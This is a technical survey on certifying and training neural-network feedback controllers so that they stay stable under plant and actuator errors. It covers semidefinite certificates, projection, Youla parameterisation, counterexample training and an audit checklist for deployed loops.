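The check in the second row can separate the two causes for tanh networks with zero biases. Their sectors shrink to a line as δ approaches zero, so the program becomes an ordinary robustness test for a linear loop. The check can't separate the causes for ReLU neurons whose equilibrium input is zero, because their sectors don't shrink. In the vehicle example, a failure at δ = 1 with sectors alone would point to the activation functions, since adding the off-by-one constraints makes the program feasible.

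A more informative method is to ask for a proof of infeasibility. In the one-neuron loop without Δ, suppose the program uses the global sector from 0 to 1. It then needs a P > 0 and a λ ≥ 0 such that

2Px(x − 3w) + λw(x − w) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero. Insert x = 1 and w = 1/3. The first term is zero for every P, and the second is 2λ/9, which is never negative. This single pair of numbers rules out every candidate at once. It also identifies the culprit, an activation function φ(v) = v/3 that lies in the sector and holds the state wherever it starts.

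The same happens with the error of gain 0.3. For r above 2.03, no choice of multipliers satisfies the certificate's condition at x = 1, w = 0.476 and q = 0.429. These values describe a motor that delivers 70% of its command. In this case the failure comes from a plant that could exist, so better multipliers wouldn't help. The engineer needs a smaller region, a different controller or evidence that the motor delivers more than 70% of its command.

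*On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback* (Gyotoku, Yuno et al., 2024) automates this search for loops in continuous time. The method solves the dual program, which has a solution exactly when the original has none. The main unknown is a positive semidefinite matrix H with one row for each state variable and each neuron. If H has rank one, it equals hhᵀ for a vector h, which contains a state and neuron outputs at which the loop is at equilibrium. Each neuron's input and output give one point on a graph. Joining these points and the origin with straight lines gives an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 for which the loop has a second equilibrium, so not every state returns to the target.

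In the example with two states and four neurons, the second equilibrium is at (0.73, 1.57). A simulation with the same activation function converges to the origin when it starts at (−0.5, −0.5), so an engineer who tried only that starting state would have missed the second equilibrium.

*Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to discrete time, the setting of most network certificates. In discrete time, the dual solution allows a state that either stays the same or changes sign at the next step, so the theorem adds a sign condition that excludes the sign change.

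Both results are about global stability and require the linear part of the loop to be stable, so they don't apply directly to a region of attraction. The culprit they produce may also be an activation function that the network doesn't contain, so the next step is to compare its graph with tanh. If the two are far apart, local sectors or off-by-one constraints may exclude the culprit. If H has a higher rank, the theorems are inconclusive, and the engineer has to tighten one description at a time instead.

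## How to train a network that satisfies the certificate

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a neural-network controller, adjusts the weights by trial and error to maximise a reward. The reward typically penalises control effort and distance from the target. It doesn't measure how well the network would control plants other than the simulated one, so training may greatly reduce robustness for a small gain in reward.

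The plant of the one-neuron loop shows how this happens. Near the origin, let the controller be u = −kx with an adjustable gain k. From x(0) = 1 the state decays as e^(−(k−1)t), so the total control effort is

∫ u² dt = k² / (2(k − 1))

Training that minimises this effort gives a controller gain of k = 2 and an effort of 2. The loop then tolerates actuator errors with gain below (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2. No certificate can cover errors of 0.6 at this k, because a motor that delivers 40% of its command gives dx/dt = 0.2x, so x grows. A controller gain just above 2.5 would pass, and its effort of 2.08 is only 4% higher. Testing the controller after training detects the failure but does not change k.

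*Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks trained without constraints with a robust linear controller on a randomly generated plant with five states. The networks reached control costs of 16 and 21, against 253 for the linear controller. Under the worst disturbances within the stated bound, both networks made the plant unstable, while the linear controller kept it stable.

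A robust network can also fail the test. Ordinary training does not keep the inputs of the activation functions small, so their sectors may be too wide for the semidefinite program to be feasible. Including the certificate in training favours networks that the test can certify.

### Projecting the command

Donti and colleagues built the guarantee into the network's last layer. They first compute a robust linear controller and its Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx by semidefinite programming. The last layer then replaces the network's command at every state with the nearest command that makes V decrease fast enough under the worst-case model error.

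For example, let the plant be dx/dt = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.2|x|, and require V = x² to fall at a rate of at least 0.2V. For positive x, this means u ≤ −1.3x. The layer leaves unchanged any command that satisfies this inequality and replaces any other with −1.3x.

On the random plant, a network with this layer reached a cost of 33 and stayed stable under the worst disturbances. However, its worst-case cost was 2,321, compared with 1,009 for the linear controller, because the layer guarantees stability but not a low cost. The bound on w holds at every instant, so it excludes actuator lags. Every network also has to use the linear controller's V.

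### Projecting the weights

In their work on stability margins, Junnarkar and colleagues project the weights instead, so the deployed controller needs no extra layer. Their network has a state of its own, which helps when the sensors measure only part of the plant's state. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take one reinforcement-learning step, which gives new weights θ′.
2. With θ′ fixed, search for a matrix P and multipliers that certify the required disk margin. If they exist, keep θ′.
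3. Otherwise, replace θ′ with a nearby set of weights that has a certificate.

With the single gain k and a required tolerance of 0.6, step 3 would move a gain of 2.4 back to just above 2.5. The step is harder for a network because the inequalities contain products of the weights with P and the multipliers, so searching for all three together is not a convex problem.

A change of variables removes most of these products. The simplest case is a linear controller u = Kx for a plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu. The function V = xᵀPx falls if

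(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) ≺ 0

which contains the product PBK. Multiply from both sides by S = P⁻¹ and write Y = KS. The condition becomes

AS + SAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0

which is linear in S and Y. A solver can find both, and K = YS⁻¹ recovers the controller. Nothing is lost, because every K and P that satisfy the original condition correspond to some S and Y.

A controller with its own state needs a longer version, which Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali developed for linear controllers in 1997. It splits P and its inverse into blocks:

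P = [S U; Uᵀ ⋆] and P⁻¹ = [R V; Vᵀ ⋆]

The new unknowns are S, R and certain combinations of these blocks with the controller's weights. Junnarkar and colleagues also treat the products of the activation functions' multipliers and the weights that feed those functions as unknowns. The inequalities are linear in all these unknowns as long as the multiplier for the plant's uncertainty block stays fixed. Factoring I − RS into VUᵀ then recovers a controller.

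This recovered controller is certified, but it may not be the certified controller closest to θ′, because a small change in the new variables can mean a large change in the weights. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore keep only its P and multipliers. With these fixed, they solve a second convex problem to find the certified weights nearest to θ′.

### The flexible rod on a cart

Junnarkar and colleagues test the method on a simulated cart that carries a flexible metal rod with a mass on top. The reward favours small commands and a state close to zero. Training uses the four-state flexible model, while the certificate uses a two-state rigid model. The projected network has 16 neurons and must have a symmetric disk margin of 0.353.

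| Controller | Certified disk margin | Reward (at most 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained networks | None | About 3,000 each |
| Projected network | 0.353 | About 2,250 |
| Linear controller, projected in the same way | 0.353 | About 1,500 |

Averaged over three training runs, enforcing the certificate reduces the network's reward by a quarter, which leaves it halfway between the rewards of the linear controller and the unconstrained networks. A disk margin of 0.353 guarantees a gain margin of 3 decibels and a phase margin of 20°, about half of the typical requirements. Enforcing a stricter margin would presumably reduce the reward further.

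The certificate doesn't cover the flexible rod. Under very fast forces, the rod's tip moves in the opposite direction from what the rigid model predicts, by about 13% of the predicted amount. The disk contains no negative factors, so the flexible plant lies outside the certified set. The simulated loop worked, but the margin doesn't guarantee that result.

### Dissipativity synthesis for more general errors

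Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, extend the projection to plants whose uncertainty block satisfies an integral quadratic constraint, and to requirements beyond stability. They express the requirement as dissipativity. With an outside disturbance d and an output e that should stay small, a loop is dissipative if some non-negative stored quantity V satisfies

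V(T) − V(0) ≤ ∫ s(d, e) dt, taken from 0 to T, for every T

The function s is the supply rate. Setting s = 0 and requiring V to be positive away from the target gives stability. Setting s = γ²|d|² − |e|² instead limits the loop's gain from d to e to γ.

The constraint on Δ may include a frequency weight, so the guarantee can cover actuator lags. The method moves the weight into the plant, which leaves an uncertainty block with gain at most one. Both the weight and its inverse must be stable. The motor weight from the data-sheet example, (0.05s + 0.1)/(0.05s + 1), meets this condition. The rational weight for time delays also meets it, because of the small constant 10⁻⁶ in its numerator. The experiments don't include a lag weight or a delay.

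For a fixed constraint on Δ and a fixed supply rate, Junnarkar and colleagues prove that the inequalities produced by the change of variables have a solution exactly when some controller with as many states as the plant passes the original test with positive definite P and multipliers. Adding a weight adds states to the plant, and therefore to the controller.

The test itself is more restrictive because it describes every activation function by the global sector from 0 to 1. The linear part of the controller therefore has to stabilise every plant in the set even when every neuron outputs zero. The controller −3 tanh(x) cannot pass because it has no linear part, but −3x plus a limited nonlinear correction can.

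In a pendulum experiment with a reward for low effort, the certified network reached a final reward similar to that of unconstrained networks and higher than that of a certified linear controller. The sector for gravity's torque holds only for angles between −180° and 180°, so the guarantee is local, and the reported results don't include a region of attraction. The analysis also omits the motor's torque limit.

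The model of the flexible rod is the rigid model plus an error Δ(s)/s, with the gain of Δ limited to 0.1. The certificate bounds the gain from a command disturbance to the state at 0.99. The certified network's reward was slightly lower than that of an unconstrained network of the same form and much higher than the linear controller's.

The limit of 0.1 was meant to make the set contain the flexible rod, but with the printed parameters the set narrowly excludes it. At the rod's resonance, the difference between the two models requires a Δ of gain 0.110, whatever the rod's stiffness (assuming the undefined mass m_r is the mass at the tip). The required gain exceeds 0.1 only in a narrow band of frequencies, so the excess is easy to miss on a plot. Repeating the synthesis with a limit of 0.11 would bring the rod into the set.

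Each projection requires solving several semidefinite programs, which grow with the number of neurons. On the rod, the certified network also needed a learning rate one-fifth that of the other controllers to train stably. Junnarkar and colleagues list scalability, training speed and training stability as future work. Shah and Cortés (2025) warn in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* that adding such constraints to reinforcement learning could slow it down and limit what the network can express.

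### Controllers that are stable for every parameter value

Projection is unnecessary if every choice of parameters gives a stable loop. The construction starts from a controller that already stabilises the plant and adds a learned correction r. In the one-neuron plant near the origin, with an outside disturbance d,

dx/dt = x + u + d, with u = −3x + r

The controller also runs a model of this loop without the disturbance, dx̂/dt = −2x̂ + r. The difference e = x − x̂ then follows

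de/dt = −2e + d

The correction r has cancelled out, so a learned system Q that computes r from e can't affect its own input. Q therefore adds no new feedback loop, and the whole system remains stable as long as Q is stable. For example, with r = ge, both eigenvalues of the loop are −2 for every g.

Control engineers call Q the Youla parameter. In 1976 Youla and colleagues used such a parameter to describe all linear controllers that stabilise a given linear plant. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) notes that several early extensions to nonlinear plants required the inverse of an operator, which complicates the optimisation.

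Q has to stay stable during training. The one-state system q(k+1) = aq(k) + e(k) is stable for every θ if a = tanh(θ). A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) applies the same idea to a linear system connected to activation functions. It computes its weights from free parameters so that any two trajectories with the same input approach each other. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the network without solving a semidefinite program at each step.

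*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) combined the Youla parameterisation with recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs). *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) proved that, for linear plants with partial measurements, this combination can approximate any stabilising nonlinear controller. In the paper's simulations, it converged faster than existing methods and found better controllers. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2023) tested it in simulations of a magnetic suspension and a rotary-arm pendulum, where it performed about as well as existing methods and withstood adversarial disturbances better.

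When the sensors measure only part of the state, an observer has to estimate the rest, and Q receives the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these differences "surprises" and shows that the guarantee weakens when a nonlinear plant is only partly measured and subject to unknown disturbances. Two trajectories may no longer converge. However, the starting state's effect on the response to known inputs, such as reference signals, still dies out, and unknown disturbances cause only bounded deviations.

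Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers*, proves a local result for nonlinear plants whose full state is measured. A controller makes the target locally exponentially stable if and only if it is the sum of a linear controller and the output of stable internal dynamics. Engineers can train the internal dynamics freely, but the theorem guarantees convergence only from some neighbourhood of the target, whose size it does not specify.

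### Which plant errors the built-in guarantee survives

"Stable for every parameter value" refers to the plant in the model. Outside disturbances don't endanger it, but an error in the model does, because r then affects e and closes a feedback loop through Q. In the example with r = ge and g ≥ 0, suppose the motor delivers a constant fraction m of its command, with m ≤ 1. The loop is stable only if

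m > (2 + g)/(6 + g)

| g | Weakest motor that leaves the loop stable |
|---|---|
| 0 (no learned correction) | 33% |
| 8 | 71% |
| 100 | 96% |

All three controllers are equally stable on the model. If a large g improves the reward, training can remove almost all of the original controller's robustness without any warning.

Limiting the gain of Q solves this problem. If the motor delivers 70% of its command, every stable Q with gain below 7.3 keeps the example stable. *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (2024) proves more generally that if the plant is already stable and the model error has finite gain, a sufficiently small gain of the free operator preserves stability. *Boosting the transient performance of reference tracking controllers with neural networks* (2025) extends this to loops that follow a reference signal, provided the model error has finite incremental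 gain.

RENs and the controllers in *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) can enforce such a limit for all parameter values. To set the limit, the engineer still needs a bound on the model error, including the error from any neglected delay. Zhou and colleagues say that these parameterisations mainly target single plants, not groups of agents that exchange delayed messages.

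The controller has to simulate a model of the plant while it operates, which takes little computation. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses this structure.

### Imitating a robust controller

A robust controller is sometimes too slow for the hardware, as model predictive control can be because it solves an optimisation problem at every time step. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train a network to imitate such a controller and treat the difference between the network's commands and the controller's as a bounded input disturbance. They design the predictive controller to tolerate that disturbance, so its guarantee also applies to the network.

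The difference between the network's output and that of the controller it imitates must stay within the bound at every state in the region, including states between the training samples, so the method needs Lipschitz bounds. The design must tolerate the largest possible imitation error in addition to real disturbances.

### Training on counterexamples

The methods so far rely on a description of the network that keeps the computation convex or removes the need for it. In their 2026 work on adversarial training, Junnarkar and colleagues give up convexity and train the controller, the function V and the multipliers together:

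1. Start from a controller and a quadratic V computed by semidefinite programming.
2. Draw random combinations of state, disturbance and model error. From these, follow the gradient towards combinations that violate the conditions on V, and store the worst ones.
3. Adjust all trainable parameters to reduce the violations. A further term in the loss rewards a larger region.
4. When the search has found no violations for a while, simulate the loop from a larger box of states. Extend the training range to cover the trajectories that converge.
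5. After training, use α,β-CROWN to prove the conditions on as large a region as possible.

The search in step 2 can miss a violation, so only step 5 produces a certificate.

Two experiments test the method on a simulated pendulum whose controller has two states and eight neurons. The first bounds the gain from a disturbance torque to the pendulum's state. The second requires stability when the motor's torque may be wrong by up to 25%. The areas are in the plane of angle and angular velocity, and the times include training and verification.

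| Certificate | Area, gain bound | Area, 25% torque error | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial controller and V, semidefinite test | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.03 and 0.03 |
| Initial controller and V, α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 | 9 and 21 |
| Initial controller, trained V | 10.8 | 7.1 | 36 and 106 |
| Trained controller and V | 12.5 | 8.1 | 32 and 115 |

The factor of 78 compares the last row with the first in the gain experiment. Most of it comes from better verification, because α,β-CROWN certifies a region 51 times larger for the same controller and the same V. Training V adds a factor of 1.32, and training the controller as well adds another 1.16. An engineer with a finished controller could therefore get most of the improvement without retraining the controller.

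The factor of 78 also comes from an experiment without model error, since the disturbance torque acts on an exactly known pendulum. With the torque error, the total factor is 10, of which verification contributes 7.6. The region is smaller partly because a motor at 75% strength can't hold the pendulum more than about 50° from upright, so a pendulum released at rest beyond that angle falls whatever the controller does.

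The semidefinite baseline could probably be stronger, because it describes the sine and the saturation with sectors but not slope constraints. The areas also count a plant state as certified if at least one initial controller state puts the pair inside the region, so the usable region may be smaller if the controller always starts at zero. α,β-CROWN proves only strict inequalities, so the check leaves out a small ball around the target, where both sides approach zero. Proving convergence inside that ball requires a separate argument, such as a semidefinite test.

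The quadratic constraint on the torque error applies at every instant, which excludes actuator lags, delays and all other errors with memory. Replacing it with an integral constraint is difficult because α,β-CROWN requires a bounded range for every variable, and an integral constraint doesn't limit the error at any given moment. The method also splits the range of every state into pieces, so computation can grow rapidly with the number of states. These experiments had four states, two for the pendulum and two for the controller, and the longest took almost two hours on a fast graphics processor.

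### Randomising the simulator

Many engineers make a controller more robust by randomly varying the simulator's parameters during training. Each episode uses a different mass, friction, delay or motor strength. This works with any network and any effect the simulator can reproduce, including lags, and needs no linear model or semidefinite program.

Randomising the dynamics during training gives no certificate, like any set of simulations, and training optimises only the average result. For example, if the motor's strength is drawn uniformly between 40% and 160% of its nominal value, the loop with the k = 2 controller is unstable at strengths below 50%, which occur in about 8% of episodes. Even at 40%, the state grows by only 49% in two seconds, the length of an episode in the rod experiment, so no episode shows an obvious failure.

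Replacing random changes with an opponent that learns to disturb the controller makes training harder, but still does not guarantee stability. Donti and colleagues tested this method, called robust adversarial reinforcement learning, on several plants. On the random plant described above, the trained controller had a cost of 27 in normal conditions but became unstable under the worst disturbances. On a simulated cart with a balancing pole, it remained stable under the worst disturbances, with a cost of 41.2 compared with 42.2 for the robust linear controller. Nothing in the training process showed which controller would remain stable.

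### Choosing a method

The kind of plant error matters most, because a method that can't represent a lag can't protect against one.

| Situation | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear plant; lags, vibrations or delays | Projection with an integral quadratic constraint | Semidefinite programs during training; small networks |
| Accurate model and a good existing controller | Youla parameter with limited gain | A plant model running inside the controller |
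| Strongly nonlinear plant with few states; errors without memory | Training on counterexamples | Minutes to hours of verification |
| Robust predictive controller that is too slow | Imitation | Lipschitz bounds; tolerance reserved for imitation errors |
| No usable bound on the plant error | Randomised simulator | No certificate |

A randomised simulator also works well with the other methods. Projection, for example, allows any simulator during training, as long as the certificate uses a plant model with a valid bound on its errors.

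If no single controller can cover the whole set of plant errors, the engineer can divide the set. *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers*, a Berkeley thesis, proposes a clustering method that splits a large finite set of possible errors into a few smaller sets, each with its own controller. The engineer then needs a reliable way to tell which set contains the real plant's error.

After training with any of these methods, the full program for trained networks is worth running on the final weights. Projection uses global sectors and simple multipliers to keep training fast, but local sectors and comparisons over time may certify a larger plant error for the same network.

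## How to check that the certificate applies to the real system

A certificate applies only to the matrices and constraints that an engineer gave to the solver. The deployed loop also runs on a clock, uses an estimator, rounds numbers and starts with state left from earlier operation, so a reviewer has to check that the matrices and constraints account for these. Checks that can change the semidefinite program come first, because every change means solving it again.

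| Check | Sign of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every known mismatch is inside the uncertainty set | Some signal produces a larger error than the bound allows | Move the effect into the nominal plant or give it its own block |
| 2. One program contains all mismatches | Separate certificates for delay, motor strength and saturation | Solve once with every block present |
| 3. Equilibrium, estimator, sampling and number format match the deployed loop | A nonzero command at the target; a filter or rounding step that the model lacks | Rebuild the model from the deployed code |
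| 4. Δ starts at rest | Vibration or commands in transit at time zero | Add them to the state, wait, or shrink the region |
| 5. The solver's numbers satisfy the inequalities | An eigenvalue of the wrong sign, or one smaller than the rounding error | Solve again with a larger margin |
| 6. The guarantee is the one the application needs | A stable loop that misses its target or fails in a gust | Certify a bound on the deviation |
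| 7. Attempts to break the certificate fail | A run that diverges from inside the certified region | Look for the omitted effect or the error in the proof |

### Is every known mismatch inside the set?

A reviewer can follow the signal from sensor to actuator and name the block that represents each device on the way. Any device without a block is missing from the model, and a device that has one can still lie outside the uncertainty set if the bound is too small.

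In the vehicle example, Yin and colleagues limit the steering error to a gain of 0.1. Suppose the command arrives one sample late. If it alternates between +1 and −1, the wheels receive −1 whenever the command is +1, so the error is 2, twenty times the limit. Even a single pulse exceeds the limit, because the error contains both the missing pulse and the late one, and is √2 times the size of the command. For a sine wave of frequency ω delayed by τ, the error has a gain of 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, so a delay of one 0.02-second sample stays within the limit only for frequencies under 5 rad/s, or one steering cycle every 1.3 seconds.

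Raising the limit to 2 would not help. The set would then include steering that ignores every command, and no controller can return the car to its lane with that. If the command is always exactly one sample late, the engineer can store the last command as an extra state of the nominal plant. If it is late only some of the time, the error q(k) is either zero or g(k) = u(k−1) − u(k), so

q(k) (g(k) − q(k)) ≥ 0

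at every step, however the delay switches. This constraint is hard, and its filter stores only one past command.

Each constraint also needs a test for typing errors. The reviewer first sends random signals through a block in the set and confirms that the sum never becomes negative. The reviewer then confirms that some signal makes the sum negative for a block that the constraint should exclude, such as an amplifier with twice the permitted gain. The delay constraint printed by Montazeri and Siami fails this second test, because every signal satisfies it.

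### Were all the mismatches present at once?

Near the target, the one-neuron loop tolerates a constant delay of up to 0.435 seconds at nominal motor strength. With no delay, it tolerates any increase in motor strength. But if the motor delivers 150% of its command, the delay limit drops to 0.307 seconds. A certificate for delays up to 0.4 seconds and another for strengths up to 150% can therefore both be correct without covering the two changes together. At 150% strength with a delay of 0.35 seconds, the loop is unstable.

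The loop tolerates a single lag of up to 1 second, but a 0.5-second motor lag combined with a 0.5-second sensor filter lag makes it unstable. Sensor filters are easy to forget because they are often in the sensor's own software rather than the controller code.

### Does the model match the deployed loop?

The robust theorem of Yin and colleagues requires the equilibrium to be at the origin for every admissible Δ, whereas their first theorem, for an exactly known linear plant, allows it anywhere. If a bias adds 0.1 to every command of the one-neuron controller, the state settles at 0.05 with a motor at full strength and at 0.064 with a motor at 70%. The equilibrium then depends on Δ, so the robust theorem does not apply. The engineer can fix this by subtracting the network's output at the target from every command. A constant load, such as a slope or a steady wind, also moves the equilibrium,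 but the engineer cannot subtract it without knowing its size.

The theorem also assumes that the network receives the state itself or a fixed linear function of it. Many robots measure only positions and estimate speed from the difference between the last two readings, so the network's input also depends on a past reading. A linear estimator should be modelled as part of the nominal plant, with its own states. The certified region then covers pairs of true state and estimate, and the reviewer has to check that the initial pair lies inside it.

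Sampling errors often come from the way engineers convert a differential equation into steps. Euler's method, the simplest conversion, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. Near the target, it multiplies the one-neuron loop's state by 1 − 2h per step, where h is the sampling period, so the loop appears stable for every h below 1 second. The exact factor is 3 − 2eʰ. At h = 0.8 seconds, Euler's method gives −0.6, but the real loop has a factor of −1.45 and diverges. At 0.02 seconds, the two factors differ by only 0.0004. The matrix exponential gives the exact conversion for a linear plant, but a nonlinear plant needs a separate bound on the conversion error.

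Sensor rounding can make a convergence claim false. If the sensor in the one-neuron loop rounds to the nearest 0.1, it reads zero whenever the state is within 0.05 of the target. The controller then does nothing, and the state drifts away until the reading changes, so the state never settles. An engineer can certify at most that the state reaches a small neighbourhood of the target and stays there.

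Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, give a method that suits such loops because it does not require the network to be continuous. They look for a set that the state cannot leave as long as the disturbance at each step is bounded. Finding such a set proves that states, measurements and commands stay within stated limits forever, but does not prove convergence.

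Rounded weights are easier to handle because they enter the semidefinite program as constants, so the engineer can run it on the deployed weights instead of those from training. If the hardware computes tanh from a table, the sector and slope bounds must hold for the table's values. A coarse table has jumps, so it has no finite slope bound.

### What the loop remembers at time zero

The robust theorem assumes that Δ starts with no stored energy, but a controller often takes over from another one while commands are still in transit.

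Suppose the one-neuron loop has a command delay of 0.1 seconds and starts at x = 2.5. If no commands are in transit, the state grows to 2.76 before the network's first command arrives. The motor then pulls it back with a force of at least 2.96, and it converges. But if a previous controller pushed outwards with a force of 3 for its last 0.1 seconds, the state reaches 3.08 before the network's first command arrives, and a force of 3 can't bring it back. The two cases differ only in the commands in transit at the start.

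The safest fix is to include the stored quantities in the state, as the discrete-time delay model does with past commands. The certified region then shows which combinations of position and stored commands are safe.

Another option is to wait, but this can take a long time. A vibration that takes 5 seconds to fall to 37% of its size takes 23 seconds to fall to 1%. An unstable plant also needs another controller to keep it stable during the wait.

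The engineer can also reserve part of the region. If leftover energy can make the IQC sum as low as −E, the proof still gives V(N+1) ≤ V(0) + E, so every start with V(0) ≤ 1 − E is safe. The hand-made certificate for a motor error of gain 0.3 shows the cost. It used V = x², covered |x| ≤ 2 and had a multiplier of 2.33. Let the motor's error be linear with gain at most 0.28, plus a leftover force q₀ that starts at 0.5 and decays with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The leftover force has energy ‖q₀‖² = 0.0125, and the total error satisfies

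‖q‖² ≤ (0.28‖u‖ + ‖q₀‖)² ≤ 0.09‖u‖² + 7.76‖q₀‖²

V can therefore rise by at most 2.33 · 7.76 · 0.0125 = 0.226, and the region shrinks from 2 to √(4 − 0.226) = 1.94. The gain bound had to drop from 0.3 to 0.28 because the leftover force can add to the error that new commands cause.

### Do the solver's numbers hold?

Solvers stop when an answer is nearly right. A reviewer does not need to trust the solver, because any P, Λ and M that satisfy the inequalities prove the result, wherever they came from. The check has four steps:

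1. Treat the returned numbers as exact. Make P symmetric, set slightly negative entries of Λ to zero and confirm that M belongs to the family of valid multipliers.
2. Compute the left side of the main inequality in interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with an interval that certainly contains it. This gives a limit η on the error in each entry.
3. Show that the largest eigenvalue lies below −nη, where n is the number of rows. Errors of at most η per entry cannot move an eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix by more than nη. The eigenvalue computation needs an error bound too, or the reviewer can factorise the matrix in exact fractions.
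4. Repeat this for P itself and for the inequalities that keep the ellipsoid within the first-layer bounds.

For the motor with an error of gain 0.3, the main inequality has this matrix in the variables x, w and q:

| | x | w | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −1.856 | 2.928 | 1 |
| w | 2.928 | −6.113 | 0 |
| q | 1 | 0 | −2.33 |

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is about −0.017, so the proof still holds if each entry is wrong by up to 0.005. The matrix depends on the lower sector bound of tanh, which is 0.482. If the bound is 0.47 instead, one eigenvalue becomes positive and the proof fails.

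Larger programs allow less error in each entry. With off-by-one constraints, the vehicle program has about 130 rows, and Yin and colleagues enforce a margin of 10⁻⁶, so the allowed error per entry is less than 8 · 10⁻⁹. Rounding a weight near 1 to single precision changes it by up to 6 · 10⁻⁸, which is another reason to certify the deployed weights.

Instead of using the margin, Yin and colleagues suggest solving with "⪯ 0" and then checking whether the constraint is active, meaning that the largest eigenvalue is zero. Comparing the eigenvalue with zero also requires an error bound. If the check fails narrowly, a margin of 10⁻⁴ or a better scaling of the states often helps. If only the first-layer inequalities fail, multiplying P, Λ and M by a number slightly above 1 fixes them but makes the ellipsoid slightly smaller.

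### What stability leaves out

A stability certificate does not limit the response to disturbances or the error when the target moves. The one-neuron loop returns to its target from any start within 2.98 of it. But its net restoring force, 3 tanh(x) − x, peaks at 1.30, so a larger constant disturbance drives the state from the target to infinity. If an operator moves the target to 1 by giving the network x − 1 instead of x, the state settles at 1.59.

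*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) bounds how far the real loop can deviate from a reference model, which is the nominal plant under a trusted linear controller. Both start in the same state and receive the same external signal d.

Subtracting the two loops leaves a difference between two commands, which they split in two:

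- The network's command at the real state minus its command at the reference state. By the mean value theorem, this equals the network's slope at some point between the two states, times the difference between the states.
- The network's command at the reference state minus the trusted controller's command there. This is the training error, which they split into a linear part and a remainder with a gain bound.

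The network has now disappeared from the equations. What remains is a linear system with varying coefficients, connected to Δ and to the remainder. Two semidefinite programs then bound the difference between the real output y and the reference output ŷ, where x̂ is the reference state:

relative integral square error: ‖y − ŷ‖ < γ √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²)

supreme square error: max |y − ŷ| < σ √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²)

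The first measure limits the energy of the deviation and the second limits its peak. The earlier preprint, *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, divides by the size of the two outputs instead, so its figures are not comparable.

### The robot arm

In the first case study, a network with 13 tanh neurons controls a one-joint robot arm. The uncertainty block contains θ − sin θ, which lies in the sector [0, 0.364] for angles up to 90°. Zenati and Aouf report γ = 0.04009 and simulate two reference signals, one periodic and one not. In both plots, the arm stays inside a band around the reference model.

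The band does not follow from the theorem, because Zenati and Aouf use the energy bound as a limit on the angle at every instant. A deviation of 1 radian that lasts 1.6 milliseconds has a norm of only 0.04. The peak bound σ would give a valid band, but they report no value for it. Their band also widens for as long as the reference signal continues. If the signal and the reference angle stay at 0.5 radians, the band's half-width is 0.09 radians after 10 seconds and 0.9 radians after 1,000 seconds.

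The printed data are also inconsistent with the reported γ. With those data, the network would push the arm away from the hanging position with a torque of 11.2 per radian for small angles, in the model's units, while gravity would pull it back with only 10. The linearised loop would then be unstable, so no matrix P could satisfy the theorem's condition. The printed derivatives are probably wrong, since the simulated arm follows its reference, but a reviewer should not accept 0.04009 without repeating the computation.

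### The lander

The second study is a simulated Mars landing. A network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons imitates the guidance law of the Apollo lunar lander. That law is too nonlinear to serve as the reference, so Zenati and Aouf fit a linear model to it. They certify one γ for each coordinate, then simulate 100 landings that start more than 8 kilometres from the target in x and about 4 kilometres in y.

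| Axis | Certified γ, position | Certified γ, velocity | Final position error in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.0988 | 0.0119 | −170 to 70 m |
| y | 0.1992 | 0.0244 | −460 to 90 m |
| z | 0.1581 | 0.0158 | Not reported |

Zenati and Aouf call the simulated errors consistent with the bounds, but the bounds limit the energy of the deviation over the whole descent, while the simulated errors are distances at touchdown. The factor 0.1992 multiplies the norm of the entire reference state, which x and the altitude dominate, but they read it as 19.92% of the reference output. In the printed starting position, y is 709 metres and the distance to the target is 8.4 kilometres. If all coordinates shrink in proportion during the descent, the bound allows deviations in y more than twice as large as y itself.

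One simulated run labelled a failed landing also stays inside the plotted bounds, so an engineer who needs a safe landing has to first state the limits on position and speed at touchdown, then check whether the bound implies them.

The lander would also fail the first check in the audit. With the values printed for air density, drag coefficient, area and mass, the sector for drag along the x-axis covers speeds up to about 60 metres per second, but the descent starts at 206 metres per second.

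The method requires a known starting state, hard IQCs and a differentiable network, which excludes ReLU. The plant can start in any state because the real loop and the reference start from the same state, but Δ must start at rest. Zenati and Aouf note that their continuous-time analysis does not cover sampling, quantisation or computing delay.

### Trying to break the certificate

If a run starts inside the certified region, uses a Δ from the set and still diverges, an earlier check missed an error. Random simulation is a poor way to find such runs. Wang and colleagues (2019) studied a network that balances a pole on a cart under bounded disturbances, and reported that an optimised attack found failures that exhaustive Monte Carlo simulation missed.

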